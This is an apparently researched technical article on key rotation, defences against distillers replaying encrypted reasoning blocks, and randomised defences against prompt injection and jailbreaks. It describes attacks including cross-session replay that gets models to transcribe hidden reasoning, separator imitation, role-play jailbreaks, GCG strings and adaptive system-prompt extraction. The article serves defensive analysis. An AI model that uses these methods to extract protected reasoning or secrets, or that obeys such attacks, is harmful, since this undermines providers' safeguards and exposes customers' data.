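Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, apply this to a company with 10,000 keys that protect its employees' documents. They assume that stealing all the keys costs an attacker $10,000 and that the documents behind each key are worth $4 a year to the attacker, who therefore needs three months of access to all the keys to recover the cost. An attacker who can time thefts to follow each rotation gives up if the company rotates the keys more often than every three months, or every six months if the attacker can't time the thefts. At $1 per rotation, this costs the company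 $4 or $2 a year per key, compared with an assumed loss of $200 a year for each key an attacker holds.

Bowers and colleagues also consider a company that moves its keys to a cloud provider with better detection. They assume that the provider has a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing each key's theft, so someone who steals all 10,000 keys has only a 37% chance of escaping notice. The attack is then worth much less, and the company can wait up to 248 days between rotations.

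These results depend heavily on the cost of an attack, which may be falling as attackers use AI agents. If an agent could steal the same keys for $100 instead of $10,000, the rotation interval would shrink from three months to 22 hours. Rotating that often at $1 a time would cost about $400 a year per key, twice the loss it prevents, so the company would first have to make rotation cheaper.

### Predictable and random schedules

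Regular rotation works well only if the attacker can't learn the schedule. Someone who has stolen a key can often tell when it changes, because it stops working. If it changes every night at midnight, the attacker can return a minute later and steal the new one. Van Dijk and colleagues show that the defender then controls the resource almost none of the time, unless the defender rotates so often that the attacker gives up. Starting the schedule at a random time doesn't help, because the attacker can predict every later change after observing one.

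The defender can prevent this by choosing each interval at random. With an exponential distribution, the chance of a rotation in the next minute is always the same, however long ago the last one was, so past rotations say nothing about the next. If the defender rotates at an average rate λ and the attacker returns every δ hours, the attacker's share of the time is

(1 − e^(−λδ))/(λδ).

When the defender rotates as often as the attacker returns, λδ = 1 and the attacker has control 63% of the time. With a regular schedule, the share would be 50% if the attacker doesn't know the schedule and nearly 100% if they do. Random intervals therefore protect against an attacker who would otherwise know the schedule, but they do worse than regular ones against an attacker who wouldn't, because some gaps between rotations are very long. For the attacker who returns every 48 hours without knowing the schedule,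 switching from regular to random rotation raises their share from 25% to 43% with daily rotation, and from 6.25% to 12.5% with rotation every six hours.

Purely random intervals also waste some rotations by putting two close together. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore simulated a defender who waits a fixed time plus a random delay before each rotation. This schedule increased the defender's benefit by 15% to 140%, depending on the players' costs. They did not prove that any particular random schedule is best against an informed attacker.

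Bowers and colleagues use the game to criticise the common rule that employees must change their passwords every 90 days, because an attacker who learns the dates can keep control of an account almost permanently. In their example, a password change costs $17, control of an e-mail account is worth about $2 a day to either side, and stolen passwords sell for between $4 and $30.

When the attacker can buy each new password for $4, the defender's best exponential schedule changes it every 289 days on average, because the attacker can so easily replace it. The attacker returns every 35 days and controls the account about 94% of the time. At $18, the best average interval is still 66 days, but at $20 it drops to ten days, because it becomes worthwhile for the defender to rotate often enough to make the attacker stop. A small change in the price of an attack can therefore change the best schedule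 sharply. Bowers and colleagues note that the dollar amounts are only illustrative.

Even a random schedule may not help much if the attacker can easily check whether a stolen key still works. Someone who tries it every minute will soon notice a rotation and can start looking for the new key. The defender can make checking riskier by logging every attempt to use an old key. Legitimate programs should have switched to the new key after a rotation, so repeated use of the old one is a warning sign, although it may come from a program that someone forgot to update.

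### Where the game differs from AI systems

In FlipIt, an attacker who makes a move gains control instantly. A prober usually has to search first, and the search may fail. *A Moving Target Defense Game with Random Searching Time* adapts FlipIt to an attacker who needs a random amount of time to succeed. For a simpler example, suppose a search always takes five hours and has to start again after every rotation. A prober who restarts immediately has control for 79% of the time with daily rotation and 17% with rotation every six hours. With rotation every five hours, the prober never has control. For this kind of search, FlipIt makes frequent rotation look less useful than it is.

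The game overstates what a rotation achieves, because it gives the defender complete control even if an attack still works afterward or an intruder's program is still running on the server. Van Dijk and colleagues mention a version in which a low-effort repair works only if the attacker also used a low-effort method, and otherwise the defender must reinstall the software. They also suggest letting moves fail with some probability.

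FlipIt also assumes that nobody can control only part of the resource, a rule that *BG-FlipIn* (2025) states explicitly in its version of the game. But an agent may hold separate credentials for a database, an e-mail account and a cloud service, and stealing one may be enough to reach the others. *FlipThem* is closer to this situation because it extends the game to several resources.

The game's payoff grows steadily with time in control, so it fits an attacker who wants lasting access. Van Dijk and colleagues contrast this with an attacker on a one-time mission, who needs only one successful theft and has no use for the key afterward. Under six-hourly rotation, the attacker who returns every 48 hours has a working key only 6.25% of the time, but that means about three hours after each theft, which is long enough to copy a customer database or send a very large number of requests to a model.

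The basic game also has only one attacker, and control passes back and forth between attacker and operator. But a stolen key still works for its owner, and several people can use copies of it at once. Suppose ten attackers, acting independently, each steal the current key every 48 hours, while the operator rotates it every six. Each attacker has a working key 6.25% of the time, but at least one has a working key about 44% of the time. If they share stolen keys, all ten have access for that 44% of the time. Restricting the key to one account or session prevents this sharing, however long the key remains valid.

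## Restricting who can reuse encrypted reasoning

In 2026, AI providers' customers had software that held encrypted records of the models' hidden reasoning, and distillers tried to recover the text by reusing these records, without breaking the encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic responded partly by letting fewer accounts, models and conversations use each record.

### Why customers hold the encrypted reasoning

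Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Providers hide this reasoning from users, but the model often needs it again. For example, if the retailer's agent has worked out that the warehouse split an order into two parcels and that only one is late, it can reuse that reasoning when the customer asks for a refund.

The provider sends the model's reasoning to the customer's software as an encrypted block that the customer can't read. The software returns the block with the next request, and the provider decrypts it for the model. Tom's Hardware notes that this saves the provider from storing the reasoning on its own servers between requests. *Preserved thinking*, an Anthropic help page for developers, calls the blocks "thinking blocks" and explains that software returns them with the system prompt, the tools and the earlier messages.

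Distillers want the reasoning because a final answer leaves out how the model reached it. The security company Xint argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* that reasoning is much richer training data because it also includes abandoned approaches and corrections. Anthropic calls transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable kind of data for distillers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

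OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, describes a test of how much a model's reasoning adds when another model is trained on its work. OpenAI trained one copy of a student model on a stronger teacher's exact reasoning. It trained the other copy on what a user normally sees, which is the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the record of tool use. The training material covered coding and defensive cybersecurity.

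The student that had seen the exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of training, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). After further training, it stayed ahead only when it could use the most computing power OpenAI tested, and the other student did better with less. OpenAI still concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit how much hacking ability a copy acquires. The results support a modest version of that claim, since a distiller can evidently learn a lot from answers and summaries alone.

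### How distillers replayed the blocks

Encryption stopped customers from reading a block of reasoning, but the provider's models still had to read it, so the reasoning stayed hidden only if every model that could read the block refused to repeat it. A customer could send a block in a different conversation, from a different account or to a different model from the same company. A prober could therefore choose the model most easily prompted to reveal the reasoning, such as an older one with weaker protections.

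Researchers from MATS Research, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and the security company Snyk made the weakness public in August, according to Xakep's *В OpenAI заявляют, что прервали кампанию по дистилляции, связанную с Moonshot AI* (2026). Their paper, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), reports that some models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reveal the hidden reasoning of other models from the same provider. The researchers ran their tests in early July. Tom's Hardware reports that they could no longer repeat the attacks after the providers acknowledged their findings.

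The researchers also warned that someone could use replay to extract private data, or hide a prompt injection inside a block. A developer who publishes a transcript can check the visible text for passwords, but can't inspect the encrypted reasoning. If the retailer's agent mentioned its database key in its reasoning, a stranger might recover the key from a transcript that looked clean.

Distillers were trying a similar method at about the same time. The Tribune reports that in the campaign against OpenAI mentioned earlier, one method was to copy encrypted reasoning from one conversation and ask a model in another to decrypt and transcribe it. OpenAI says its encryption held, and that the operators neither broke into a database nor reached saved conversations directly. The campaign began on July 1 with a few requests and peaked on July 24 and 25. OpenAI had fully disrupted it by July 28.

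OpenAI described the 16,000 requests of the two busiest days as "not necessarily successful". It gave no success rate and did not name the models involved, so the campaign may have obtained a great deal of reasoning or very little. OpenAI linked some operators to Moonshot but did not know whether all the operators belonged to a single actor.

Anthropic found the same kind of reuse when it investigated Moonshot's relay, the alleged scheme in which Kimi users unknowingly received Claude's answers. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says Moonshot saved the encrypted reasoning and got Claude to turn it back into full reasoning traces in new sessions. Anthropic calls these "cross-session replay attacks". They would have let Moonshot collect encrypted reasoning while serving customers and extract its contents later.

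### Why a new encryption key would not be enough

A provider could respond by replacing the key that encrypts the reasoning and deleting the old one. Every existing block would become unreadable, including any that distillers had saved. But the provider would encrypt new blocks with the new key, and distillers could replay those just as easily.

Suppose the provider replaces the key every *T* minutes and deletes the old one at once. A distiller who replays each block *r* minutes after receiving it loses a share

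*r*/*T*

of the blocks. An ordinary conversation that lasts *L* minutes runs into a key change with probability

*L*/*T*,

as long as *L* is no greater than *T*, and the model then loses its earlier reasoning. With hourly changes, a distiller who needs one minute loses less than 2% of the blocks, while half of all 30-minute conversations lose reasoning. Daily changes would stop 0.07% of the replays and affect about 2% of the conversations. In both cases, the ordinary conversation is 30 times as likely to suffer as the replay.

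The provider could avoid disrupting customers' conversations by accepting the old key for a while after each change, but distillers could use the same grace period. To protect conversations that last a day, the provider would have to accept every block for at least a day, and a program can replay a block in seconds.

Rotating the key would still make the blocks in old published transcripts unreadable, and it would be essential if someone had stolen the key. But nobody broke the encryption in the July campaign, so rotation would have replaced a key that was still secret.

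### Tying a block to its conversation, account and model

Narrowing a block's scope makes it useless outside that scope, even if the provider created it recently. For example, the provider could store the account, the model and a hash of the conversation so far with each block. When the block comes back, the provider would recompute the hash and give the reasoning to the model only if the hash matches, the account has permission and the model is on an approved list. The check would detect even a one-word edit to an earlier message, because the edit would change the hash.

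Anthropic now checks that a thinking block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. Anthropic explains that a user could otherwise edit the conversation before a block to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. If any of these have changed, the API (the interface through which customers' software sends requests) returns an error. Developers can choose to have the affected blocks removed instead, in which case Claude answers without the reasoning in them.

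Plenty of legitimate software also edits earlier messages. The retailer might replace the first 40 messages of a long complaint with a short summary, because resending them all with each request is slow and expensive. The check can't distinguish this edit from a distiller's. Developers also insert reminders into conversations or change the available tools halfway through. Anthropic offers test versions of features that summarise old messages or change tools without breaking the check. It advises against removing blocks as a permanent solution, because this can make Claude produce much more text.

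At first, the restriction on editing applied only to API accounts created since August 31, because Anthropic saw the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse among new accounts. This spared existing customers, but distillers could still use older accounts or stolen API keys. On the newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 models, the restriction applies to every API account. It also covers customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. By contrast, when OpenAI disclosed the July campaign, the partner-hosted versions of its models did not yet have the same level of protection.

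Anthropic has also stopped older models with weaker protections from reading the reasoning traces of recent ones, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Otherwise, a distiller could get around a new model's improved refusals by passing the new model's encrypted reasoning to an older model. However, a customer who switches to an older model mid-task loses the earlier reasoning.

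On Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, only the account that created a thinking block, or an account linked to it, can use the block. Anthropic automatically links accounts in the same organisation, so colleagues can still continue each other's conversations. If the block comes from an unrelated account, the API drops it and continues with the request. The restriction protects the reasoning in leaked transcripts and makes it harder for distillers to move saved transcripts to new accounts after a ban. It should also stop a prompt injection hidden in a stranger's block from reaching the model.

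OpenAI introduced similar limits with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November. If someone changes an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*. Older OpenAI models can't read the new models' reasoning, and the company also restricts its reuse between organisations.

The table compares these limits with changing the encryption key once a day. "Unchanged" means all the messages before the block are the same, although the user can add a new message after it.

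| Attempted reuse of a block | Daily key change | Tied to conversation | Tied to account | Older models barred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same account and model, different conversation | Stops old blocks only | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Unrelated account, same model, unchanged conversation | Stops old blocks only | No effect | Stops it | No effect |
| Same account, older model, unchanged conversation | Stops old blocks only | No effect | No effect | Stops it |
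| Same account and model, unchanged conversation | Stops old blocks only | No effect | No effect | No effect |

In the last row, a distiller continues the original conversation and asks the model for its reasoning. Restricting scope can't prevent this, because an honest customer needs to use the block in the same way. The provider has to recognise the request as an extraction attempt or train the model to refuse it.

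Limits on scope also have to cover every feature that handles reasoning. OpenAI's API has a feature called compaction, which compresses a long conversation into a shorter encrypted item. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI's August fixes stopped customers from replaying reasoning directly into other models but did not cover compaction. Xint found that one model's reasoning could end up in the compressed item and that older models would then reveal it. OpenAI fixed the flaw on October 23 and paid Xint $6,000. Xint did not train a model on the reasoning it recovered, so its work doesn't show how useful the flaw would have been to a distiller.

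### Classifiers, bans and charges

Anthropic's account of its defences, published on October 12, also describes a two-stage classifier for detecting extraction attempts. Such designs often run a quick check on every request and a slower one on those that look suspicious. If the quick check wrongly flags 2% of legitimate requests and the slower one wrongly confirms 4% of those, the system blocks 0.08% of legitimate requests. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic had internal and external teams attack its classifiers and fixed the weaknesses they found.

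Anthropic puts the false positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Even at that rate, if one request in 1,000 is an extraction attempt, up to about half of the blocked requests could be legitimate. The errors may also fall mainly on a few customers, such as a company that makes a mathematics tutor and has good reason to ask for every step of a solution.

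Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, and IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) adds that Anthropic often banned them within two hours of a campaign starting. At the peak rate of the campaign Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, distillers would collect almost 250,000 exchanges in two hours, a small fraction of what they would collect in a week. A quick ban therefore greatly reduces the data they collect, even if they soon return through a proxy network. Anthropic also limits how much persistent abusers can use its models.

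Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for some requests that it blocks before Claude answers. KultureGeek reports that this applies where Anthropic estimates its filters' error rate is below 0.1%. Charging makes repeated attempts more expensive. For example, if each charged attempt costs two cents and the filters block 99 out of 100, a million successful attempts cost $20,000 when blocked attempts are free and $2 million when they are charged.

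That calculation assumes that distillers pay their own bills. If they use stolen payment cards or API keys, the victims may pay instead. KultureGeek also expects innocent customers to find the policy hard to accept. At the same price, a company that sends 10,000 requests a day and has ten blocked by mistake would pay 20 cents for those ten, so the missing answers would probably bother it more than the bill.

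### Anthropic's claimed fall in extraction

Anthropic says distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes. A distiller who used to obtain a billion tokens a month would now get between 10 million and 100 million.

No independent auditor has confirmed the figures. Anthropic can only count the extraction it detects, so if its systems miss a new method, the true total could rise while the measured total stays low. Anthropic also introduced several defences within a few weeks of each other, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

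Some of the fall may have come from distillers moving to another provider. IBTimes UK cites a report by the news site The Information, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its defences. The sources said OpenAI's protections were looser. IBTimes UK notes that no published technical evidence confirms the allegation and none of the three companies had confirmed it. If it is true, Anthropic's tighter defences did more to protect its own models than to reduce copying across the industry.

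Anthropic says the defences also meant turning away revenue from trillions of tokens of traffic, and some customers had to rewrite software that edited earlier messages. The lost revenue makes it less likely that the bans are only for show, but outsiders can't tell from it how many of the banned users were distillers.

### OpenAI's November tests

OpenAI measured its defences by attacking its own models, using six other models as automated attackers. The attackers could see only the system's replies to their requests, and they adapted their methods to those replies. In one test, they tried to recover reasoning that the target had produced for an earlier request. They succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. In another test, they tried to extract the reasoning for the current request,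 and their success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

OpenAI can't attribute either fall to a single measure, because it changed several things between the two models. It trained GPT-6.2 Astra to recognise and refuse extraction attempts while still explaining its answers to people who ask ordinary questions. Classifiers also check what users send and what the model produces, including the data it passes to tools, where reasoning could leak without appearing in the reply. OpenAI also changed the limits on reusing blocks. To measure the effect of one defence, it would have to test the same model with and without that defence.

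In the test on current requests, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. The limits on reuse probably had little to do with this, because a distiller doesn't need to replay a block to ask for reasoning that the model is producing at that moment. Training and classifiers are the more likely causes. Success at recovering earlier reasoning fell by a factor of 270, compared with 25 for current requests. The limits on reuse may explain the difference, but the two tests used different attacks, and the new training may have worked better against one of them.

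The results are OpenAI's own, and they cover the attacks its six attacking models could devise. An unfamiliar route such as the compaction flaw could have a much higher success rate. OpenAI says it is also adding some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra, so the 54.0% is not a good estimate of how vulnerable that model remains.

Even a low success rate matters if a distiller can keep trying. At the success rates from the test on earlier reasoning, a campaign of 16,000 requests would recover about 8,600 pieces of reasoning at 54.0% and about 32 at 0.2%. To collect a million pieces at the lower rate, a distiller would need about 500 million attempts, spread over accounts that OpenAI is trying to find and close.

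OKDIARIO reports that once OpenAI confirms a violation, it acts against the whole network of accounts and shares the signs it found with other providers. OpenAI reports that it has acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week this year, and that the pace rose markedly over the summer. The rise could mean that copying increased, that OpenAI got better at detecting it, or that distillers moved over from Anthropic. Each of these would increase the number of closed accounts, so that number can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

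## Randomising prompts, settings and weights

A provider can tie an encrypted block to one account, but it can't do that with a sentence that gets past a model's refusals, because anyone can type it. Researchers have instead tried to make such sentences stop working by changing the text around the user's message, the settings for choosing each word, or the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

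### A new separator for each request

The retailer's agent receives its instructions and a customer's message as one piece of text. A developer can put the message between curly brackets and tell the model to ignore any instructions inside them. But a customer who knows about the brackets can type a closing bracket, and any text after it will look like the developer's.

Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, proposed Polymorphic Prompt Assembling (PPA) to prevent prompt injection. For each request, a program picks a random pair of separators from a list and puts one before the user's text and the other after it. The system prompt specifies which pair the model should look for. The program can also pick the wording of the system prompt from a set. A customer who wants to imitate the closing separator has to guess which one the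 program picked.

The researchers started with 100 separators, ranging from single brackets to repeated symbols and emoji, and tested them against variations of their 20 strongest attacks. They kept 20 that let through fewer than 20% of the attacks, had a language model write variations of them, and repeated the process for several rounds. Each of the resulting 84 separators let through at most 10% of the attacks, and the average was 5% or less. Long separators with labels such as "BEGIN" did best. Separators made of emoji always let through at least 10%, possibly because the model treated them as decoration.

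Suppose the list has *n* separators, and an attack that guesses the wrong one still succeeds with probability *p* on average. If a correct guess always works, an attacker who knows the whole list succeeds with probability

1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*p*.

Wang and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have a 5.95% chance of success against 100 separators with *p* = 5%, and a 1.099% chance against 1,000 with *p* = 1%. For 84 separators and *p* = 5%, the chance is about 6.1%, of which only 1.2 percentage points come from correct guesses. Even an endless list would leave the attacker a 5% chance, so strengthening the separators helps more than adding new ones. As with the guessing searches described earlier, redrawing the separator at most doubles the average number of guesses, here from 42.5 to 84.

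To test PPA, the researchers collected 100 examples of each of 12 kinds of attack and sent each example five times to an agent that summarises text.

| Model | Attack success rate | Most successful kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.83% | Pretending the task is already finished (4.8%) |
| GPT-4 | 1.92% | Pretending the task is already finished (5.8%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.28% | Role playing (10.0%) |
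| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.17% | Role playing (33.4%) |

In a role-playing attack, the attacker asks the model to act as a character without restrictions. This attack doesn't depend on imitating a separator, which may be why it still worked a third of the time on Llama.

The results don't show how much the randomness contributed, because Wang and colleagues did not run the same attacks against an agent that always used one good separator. The wording of the system prompt mattered a great deal. They tried five wordings on GPT-3.5 with the same separator list, and the attack success rate ranged from 21% to 95%. The main test used the wording with the lowest rate.

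If a system chose at random among those five wordings, attacks would succeed about 47% of the time on average, more than twice the rate for the best wording alone. A prober who kept trying would also eventually meet the weakest wording. Random choice therefore only makes sense if all the options are about equally strong.

### When a separator leaks

PPA's list of 84 separators is public, and a separator that leaks in one reply can come up again in a later request. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) replaces the list with new separators generated for each request. The program hashes the time, a session number and a random number, then puts part of the result between the labels and symbols that mark the beginning or end of the user's text. A leaked separator would then match no later requests, compared with about one in 84 when using the list.

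Dorzhiev and Liu compared the two methods on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Attack | Success with the list | Success with fresh separators |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised spelling and urgency | 88% | 38% |
| Instructions split into parts | 87% | 13% |
| Several methods combined | 40% | 20% |
| Persuading the model that the context has changed | 9% | 0% |

On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the attack with disguised spelling fell only from 45% to 38%, which could be chance.

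The 87% is surprising because Wang and colleagues measured 1.6% for split instructions on the same model. They averaged over at least 100 examples, whereas Dorzhiev and Liu repeated a single example 30 times. A prober needs only one example that works, so a model can have a serious weakness even when the average is low.

The improvement probably didn't come from stopping the reuse of leaked separators, because all the attacks were fixed texts written in advance and none used a separator learned from an earlier reply. The fresh separators were also long and clearly labelled, which Wang and colleagues had already found to work well, so one fixed separator in the same style might have done as well in these tests. Measuring the benefit of changing the separator would require letting the attacker collect separators and then use them.

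With both methods, the model repeated its separators every time an attack simply asked it to. Dorzhiev and Liu suggest checking each reply for text that looks like a separator before sending it.

### Random settings and answering models

Earlier attempts changed which model answered. In *Jailbreaker in Jail*, Chen, Paliwal and Yan (2023) combined several chatbots and used another program to filter out unsafe or unhelpful answers. They report that the attack success rate fell from 37.5% to 0% and the refusal rate from 50% to 0%. The filter may have caused most of this improvement, so the result is weak evidence that changing models helps.

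Two of the same researchers later tried changing the decoding settings of a single model. A language model gives every possible next token a score. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, the token's probability is

*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

The lower the temperature, the more often the model picks the most likely token. Two other settings, top-k and top-p, exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and top-p keeps just enough of them to reach a chosen total probability.

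These settings can change how often a jailbreak works. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. Suppose one makes the model start its reply with "Here", which leads to an answer, 80% of the time and with "However", which leads to a refusal, 20% of the time. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the chance of "Here" to 67%, while halving it raises the chance to 94%. In both cases the prober can send the same prompt again. Even if new settings cut the jailbreak's chance of success to 20% per attempt, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 89% of the time.

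*FlexLLM* (Chen, Guo and Yan, 2024) considers 3,990 combinations of temperature, top-k, top-p and maximum answer length. The system tries these on a collection of harmful requests and uses the refusals to decide how often to choose each combination. It draws new settings for every request, along with one of several system prompts that ChatGPT has reworded. The published procedure chooses a combination less often if it produced refusals, which is the opposite of what a defence against jailbreaks should do. This may be a mistake in the description.

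The researchers tested four published attacks on five small open models and compared FlexLLM with six other defences. The table gives the average success rate of the four attacks.

| Model | No defence | FlexLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 33% | 15% |
| Vicuna | 9% | 3% |
| Llama 2 | 3% | 1% |
| Guanaco | 0% | 0% |
| Falcon | 0% | 0% |

Only Dolphin, a deliberately uncensored model, left much room for improvement. Chen and colleagues emphasise a fall in attack success from 74% to 0%, but the 74% was measured with a rival defence in place, which made the attack more successful. Without any defence, the attack succeeded 10% of the time.

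The researchers also tested random settings without the rest of the system. On Dolphin, attacks succeeded 49% of the time with random settings and about 51% with fixed ones. Oddly, both figures are higher than the 33% without any defence. FlexLLM's advantage seems to come from how it selects its settings and prompts, since random settings alone performed almost the same as fixed ones.

These tests also provide little evidence about a prober who adapts, because the attackers prepared their prompts on other models and never queried the defended one. In a further test, the researchers assumed an attacker who knew about the search for refusals and told the model not to apologise. Two attacks failed every time on Llama 2, but both had already failed every time on that model without a defence.

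### Salting a model's weights

Many companies build products on the same few public models, so someone can develop a jailbreak on a downloaded copy of a model and use it against every product built on that model. In *Locking it down*, Vörös (2025) proposes preventing this by giving each deployment slightly different weights. He calls the method "salting", after a technique for protecting passwords. He works for the security company Sophos, which published the results.

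Websites usually store a hash of each password. If they hash the password alone, an attacker can hash millions of common passwords once and use the resulting table to look up hashes stolen from any of them. To prevent this, a website can add a random string, called a salt, to each password before hashing it. *Hashmarks*, which considers the same attack on hashed exam answers, explains that a salt makes a ready-made table useless and forces the attacker to start again for each target. Each additional random bit doubles the work of preparing a table in advance, so a 128-bit salt makes this impractical.

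Salting a model relies on a pattern in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Earlier researchers had found that models refuse harmful requests largely through one direction in these numbers. Vörös estimates it as

*r* = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts.

He then trains the model further. In outline, the training minimises

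ordinary training loss + λ · cos(*a*, *r*),

where *a* is the model's activation on a harmful prompt, cos(*a*, *r*) measures how closely it points in the direction *r*, and λ sets how much this counts. The first part keeps the model's answers sensible and its refusals in place. The second makes it refuse by way of different activations, so that a jailbreak designed to suppress the old ones should no longer work.

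The test used 300 jailbreaks each for Llama 2 and Vicuna. Vörös made them with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses a model's weights to find a string of characters that stops the model from refusing. He included only jailbreaks that worked on the original model.

| Model | Original | Salted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100% | 2.75% |
| Vicuna | 100% | 1.35% |

Both models kept nearly the same scores on a broad knowledge test. The harmful prompts for the additional training came from the same collection as the test attacks, which might make salting look better than it is. However, when Vörös trained Llama 2 on the same material without the salting term, roughly half of the attacks still worked, so the salting term accounts for much of the improvement.

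The comparison with passwords is limited because a program draws each user's password salt at random, while the training described here always pushes the model away from the same direction *r*. Vörös suspects that the training effectively reverses that direction. If so, two companies that salt the same model could end up with similar copies, and a jailbreak found on one might work on the other, though he did not test this.

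A salted model may not withstand a new search against it, just as a password salt doesn't protect a weak password from someone who attacks that one account. All 300 jailbreaks had been prepared for the original model, and nobody searched for new ones on the salted model. A prober with only query access can't use GCG directly, but other methods need only the model's replies. Vörös names two other attack methods as future work.

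*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* also changes weights to disguise the refusal direction, but against a different attacker, one who already has the weights and wants to edit them so that the model stops refusing altogether.

### How many attacks survive a change

In the salting experiment, Vörös also tested the simpler step of changing only Llama 2's system prompt, and about 40–60% of the jailbreaks survived. By the transfer formula given earlier, a prober would need about five to seven searches to keep access through ten such changes, compared with eleven if no jailbreak survived a change.

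Replacing the whole model can also leave many attacks working. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Attacks that succeeded against the most robust models also worked on other models 44–81% of the time, while attacks on weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. An operator who switches from a robust model to a weaker one may therefore remain vulnerable to most of the attacks that already worked, and become vulnerable to new ones.

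*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes another competition, found that models from the same provider tend to share weaknesses. Switching to another version from the same provider may therefore help less than switching to a different provider's model.

Choosing a model at random for each request also lets a prober reach a vulnerable model by repeating an attack. Suppose the retailer uses five models and an attack works on only one. The attack fails on four requests out of five on average, but a prober who sends it ten times has an 89% chance of reaching the vulnerable model at least once. If the retailer knew which model was vulnerable, it would be safer using only the other four.

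### Tests against attackers who adapt

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tests of AI systems, and they recommend its product. They put three secrets, including a login token, in a system prompt and had a language model try to extract them. In each round, the attacker sent ten prompts, kept the five most successful, and used the replies to write new ones.

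A reply scored 0.3 for each secret it contained, plus smaller amounts for the agent's name and phrases from its instructions. The table shows how long each defence lasted before a reply scored 0.9 or more.

| Defence | Rounds until a score of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| None | At most 9 |
| Checking the user's input | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Fixed separators around the user's text | 84 |
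| Ranking the system prompt above the user's text | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the user's text | 277 |
| All defences except the output filter | Not reached in 500 |
| Output filter alone | Not reached in 500 |
| All defences together | Not reached in 500 |

The output filter is an ordinary program that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt, so the attacker's prompts can't override it. In six runs with the filter, alone or combined with the other defences, the researchers counted no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Without the filter, the other defences combined let fragments through in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but none of the secrets.

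The result of zero leaks is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers counted leaks in much the same way as the filter blocks them, by searching for exact text. If the model had spelled out a token one character at a time or put it in code, the filter could have let it through and the count would have missed it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of exact matching and recommend keeping secrets out of prompts altogether, which is the safer remedy for the database key in the retailer's instructions.

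The test also shows that a short trial can make a defence look stronger than it is. After 25 rounds, only the unprotected agent had leaked everything. The defence with security rules on both sides of the user's text had leaked only small fragments, but it leaked the secrets in round 277. Most attackers made no visible progress for many rounds and then suddenly succeeded, so an operator who rotates only when the leaks get worse may have no time to react.

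*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied prompt injection through material such as bills and hotel reviews. It first tested ten defences with a fixed standard attack, then used a language model to improve the attack over six rounds. The model received only each version's success rate and had no access to the defence or the agent's replies.

| Defence on GPT-4o mini | Standard attack | Improved attack |
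|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The first three try to remove planted instructions before the agent reads them. DRIFT mainly restricts what the agent may do. It held up better, but the agent completed 18 percentage points fewer of its ordinary tasks. Two other systems that restrict actions according to where information came from also did well. This suggests that limiting an agent's actions is more reliable than trying to recognise every attack, though it can make the agent less useful.

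Neither study tested a randomised defence. Deep and colleagues used fixed separators, and the separators in AutoDojo don't appear to have been random either. So these experiments can't show how well PPA, FlexLLM or salting would work against an attacker who adapts, but they help identify the kinds of attack that random changes would probably miss.

### When a new wording leaves the weakness in place

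In the test by Deep and colleagues, one attack on the fixed separators worked by burying the security rules under a large amount of plausible text. The attacker didn't need to know what the separators looked like, so choosing new random ones for each request would probably not have helped.

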